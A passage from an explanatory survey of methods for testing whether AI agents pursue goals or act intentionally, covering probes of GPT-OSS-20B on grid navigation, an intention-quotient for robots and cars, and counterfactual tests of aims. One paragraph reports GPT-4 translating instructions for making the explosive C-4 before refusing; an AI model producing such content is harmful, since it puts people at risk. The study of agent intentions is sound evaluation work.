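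*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence for OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the model a complete map of a grid as text, and it had to walk to a goal square one move at a time. They measured how often it chose the best available move and how far its distribution of moves differed from an optimal policy's.

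The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Its success rate was 98.9%, so a tester who looked only at success would have missed this.

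The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict what each square contained from the model's activity. It was right about 70% of the time, and on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Treating this decoded map as the model's belief, they checked whether each move was optimal on the map. On average, about 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map when it made these moves, although the behavioral score counts them as failures to pursue the goal.

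This explanation is plausible, but the figure should be compared with chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would account for about half of its mistakes. In a maze with one best move at each point, it would account for about a quarter. The actual rates were 88% on fairly open grids and 37% on the most maze-like ones. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (87% against 83%), which would be odd if the map accurately recorded its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents positions only approximately, and that choosing only the most likely square loses information.

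Another probe's task was to predict the model's first ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right more often before the reasoning (7.3% of the time) than after it. Random guessing would get all five right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because an agent crossing an open grid often repeats the same move.

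Unlike in Sokoban, changing a single layer's activity where the probes read it didn't affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. The probes may therefore be reading information that the model holds but doesn't use.

### Between the best and worst policies

Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner wants to know whether it meant to. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a test for such cases that needs the agent's policy and a model of its surroundings, but no probes. It compares the agent's policy with the policies that would make the outcome most and least likely. At each moment, the "intention-quotient" is

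ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_agent is the probability that the agent's policy will lead to the outcome, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities among the policies chosen for comparison. The difference between those two is the "scope of agency", which measures how much the agent could influence the outcome.

In the vase example, the robot enters a hall and then skids on a wet patch of floor:

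| Moment | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Scope | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the hall | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Skidding | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The test gives more weight to moments at which the robot had more influence:

(0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50) / (0.60 + 0.20) ≈ 0.69

The average scope is 0.40. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict, so the robot's run yields none. When the scope is high enough, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

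The next step is to examine similar runs that didn't happen. Suppose that with a dry floor, the scope is 0.70 and the quotient is 0.90. Over the two runs, the scope then averages 0.55 and the quotient about 0.79, which counts as evidence that the robot broke the vase intentionally.

One test of this method used a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the car's view. The original run had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18. After 20 extra scenarios that varied the road surface, the view and the pedestrian's caution, the averages were 0.84 and 0.50, which was enough to find intention. Two other driving policies were almost impossible to tell apart from this one in the original run. With extra scenarios, one scored 0.14. The other scored 0.53, still in the undecided range, when the procedure reached its limit of 100 scenarios.

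One well-chosen variation was enough to distinguish the three policies, which a single crash could not do. But a high quotient doesn't always indicate intention. A robot rushing through the hall to deliver a parcel may be almost as likely to break the vase as one that is trying to break it. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete because they don't know the agent's beliefs.

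### Would the agent still bother?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that can separate aims from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome certain to happen anyway, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and starting the fire is worth −1, so burning the garage is worth 9 in total and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer would pay him regardless, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed regardless, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so destroying it is a side effect. By the same reasoning, the hurried robot doesn't intend to break the vase, because it would still rush if the vase were certain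 to break.

Testers usually don't know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, in which testers guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels carried on to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change course. In ordinary levels, both agents could get the coin and earn the same score.

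The test is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests it intended to get the user medical help. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

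Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Testers could check this by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user already knows how to make it. They should also repeat each prompt to rule out chance. More generally, the behavioral version is guaranteed to agree with the original definition only if the agent responds optimally to every change and the tester's picture of cause and effect matches the agent's.

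### Does intention require planning?

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from the view, which they attribute partly to Bratman, that an agent with limited resources must plan to achieve a goal. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that intention doesn't require planning. They compare a model-free agent to "System 1", the fast, automatic thinking that some psychologists contrast with slow deliberation. After training, such an agent just looks up an action for its current situation.

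Ashton and Franklin point out that people often act intentionally out of habit. They also use the legal theorist R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone intends to cause a result if they want it, believe the action might cause it, and act because of that belief. None of this explicitly requires planning. They suggest that an agent's reward can stand in for the desire, and that training can stand in for the belief because it makes an action more likely if the action tends to bring about the rewarded result.

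They admit that this may stretch the meaning of "belief", since the agent can't predict what its action will do. They also conclude that model-free agents can perhaps be called intentional only together with their training environment. This is close to Butlin's view that the reason for an agent's behavior lies in how it learned. Their motive is partly practical. Some laws, such as those against fraud, depend on intent, and courts couldn't enforce them against the use of algorithms if nobody would attribute intent to an algorithm.

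The dispute is partly about two meanings of "intention". Ward and colleagues try to capture having an aim, which a habit can have, while Bratman is mainly concerned with deciding today what to do tomorrow, which a habit needn't involve. Both formal tests can provide evidence of an aim but not of a plan, because they use only what a policy does, and a long table of situations and actions could pass them without any planning.

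Bush and colleagues found that their model-free Sokoban agent builds and revises a plan before it moves. This also undermines the claim that model-free agents only look up actions. "Model-free" describes how an agent was built and trained, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what it does when it acts.

### Beyond the tested conditions

Evidence of planning can help testers predict what an agent will do in a new situation. If a wall blocks its usual route, an agent that relies on habit is likely to do badly, while one that plans may find a way around. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent changing its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. Testers would have had no reason to expect this from a score on ordinary levels.

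A probe can't separate two things that always occur together in the data. Suppose researchers used only ordinary levels to train a probe to predict the coin's location from the first CoinRun agent's activations. The probe would succeed even if the network tracked only the end of the level, because the coin is always there. The researchers would have to move the coin to learn whether the network tracks the coin itself, just as they would without a probe.

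The other methods also depend on the conditions researchers choose. The formula Simmons-Edler and colleagues used to predict positions worked in new arenas, but they think this was probably because all the arenas shared the same grid and compass directions. Arghal and colleagues always showed the model the whole grid, because language models did badly when shown only part of it. The conclusion about the car covers only certain ranges of road surface and pedestrian behavior, and it assumes that a model with about 120,000 states includes everything relevant to the crash.

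Looking inside an agent can make a single episode much more informative. Bush and colleagues can use their probe to read the Sokoban agent's plan before its first move and see whether it leads to a solution. But they needed 3,000 episodes to train the probe and 400 specially designed levels to show that the plan influenced the agent. They would have to repeat much of this work for a different network.
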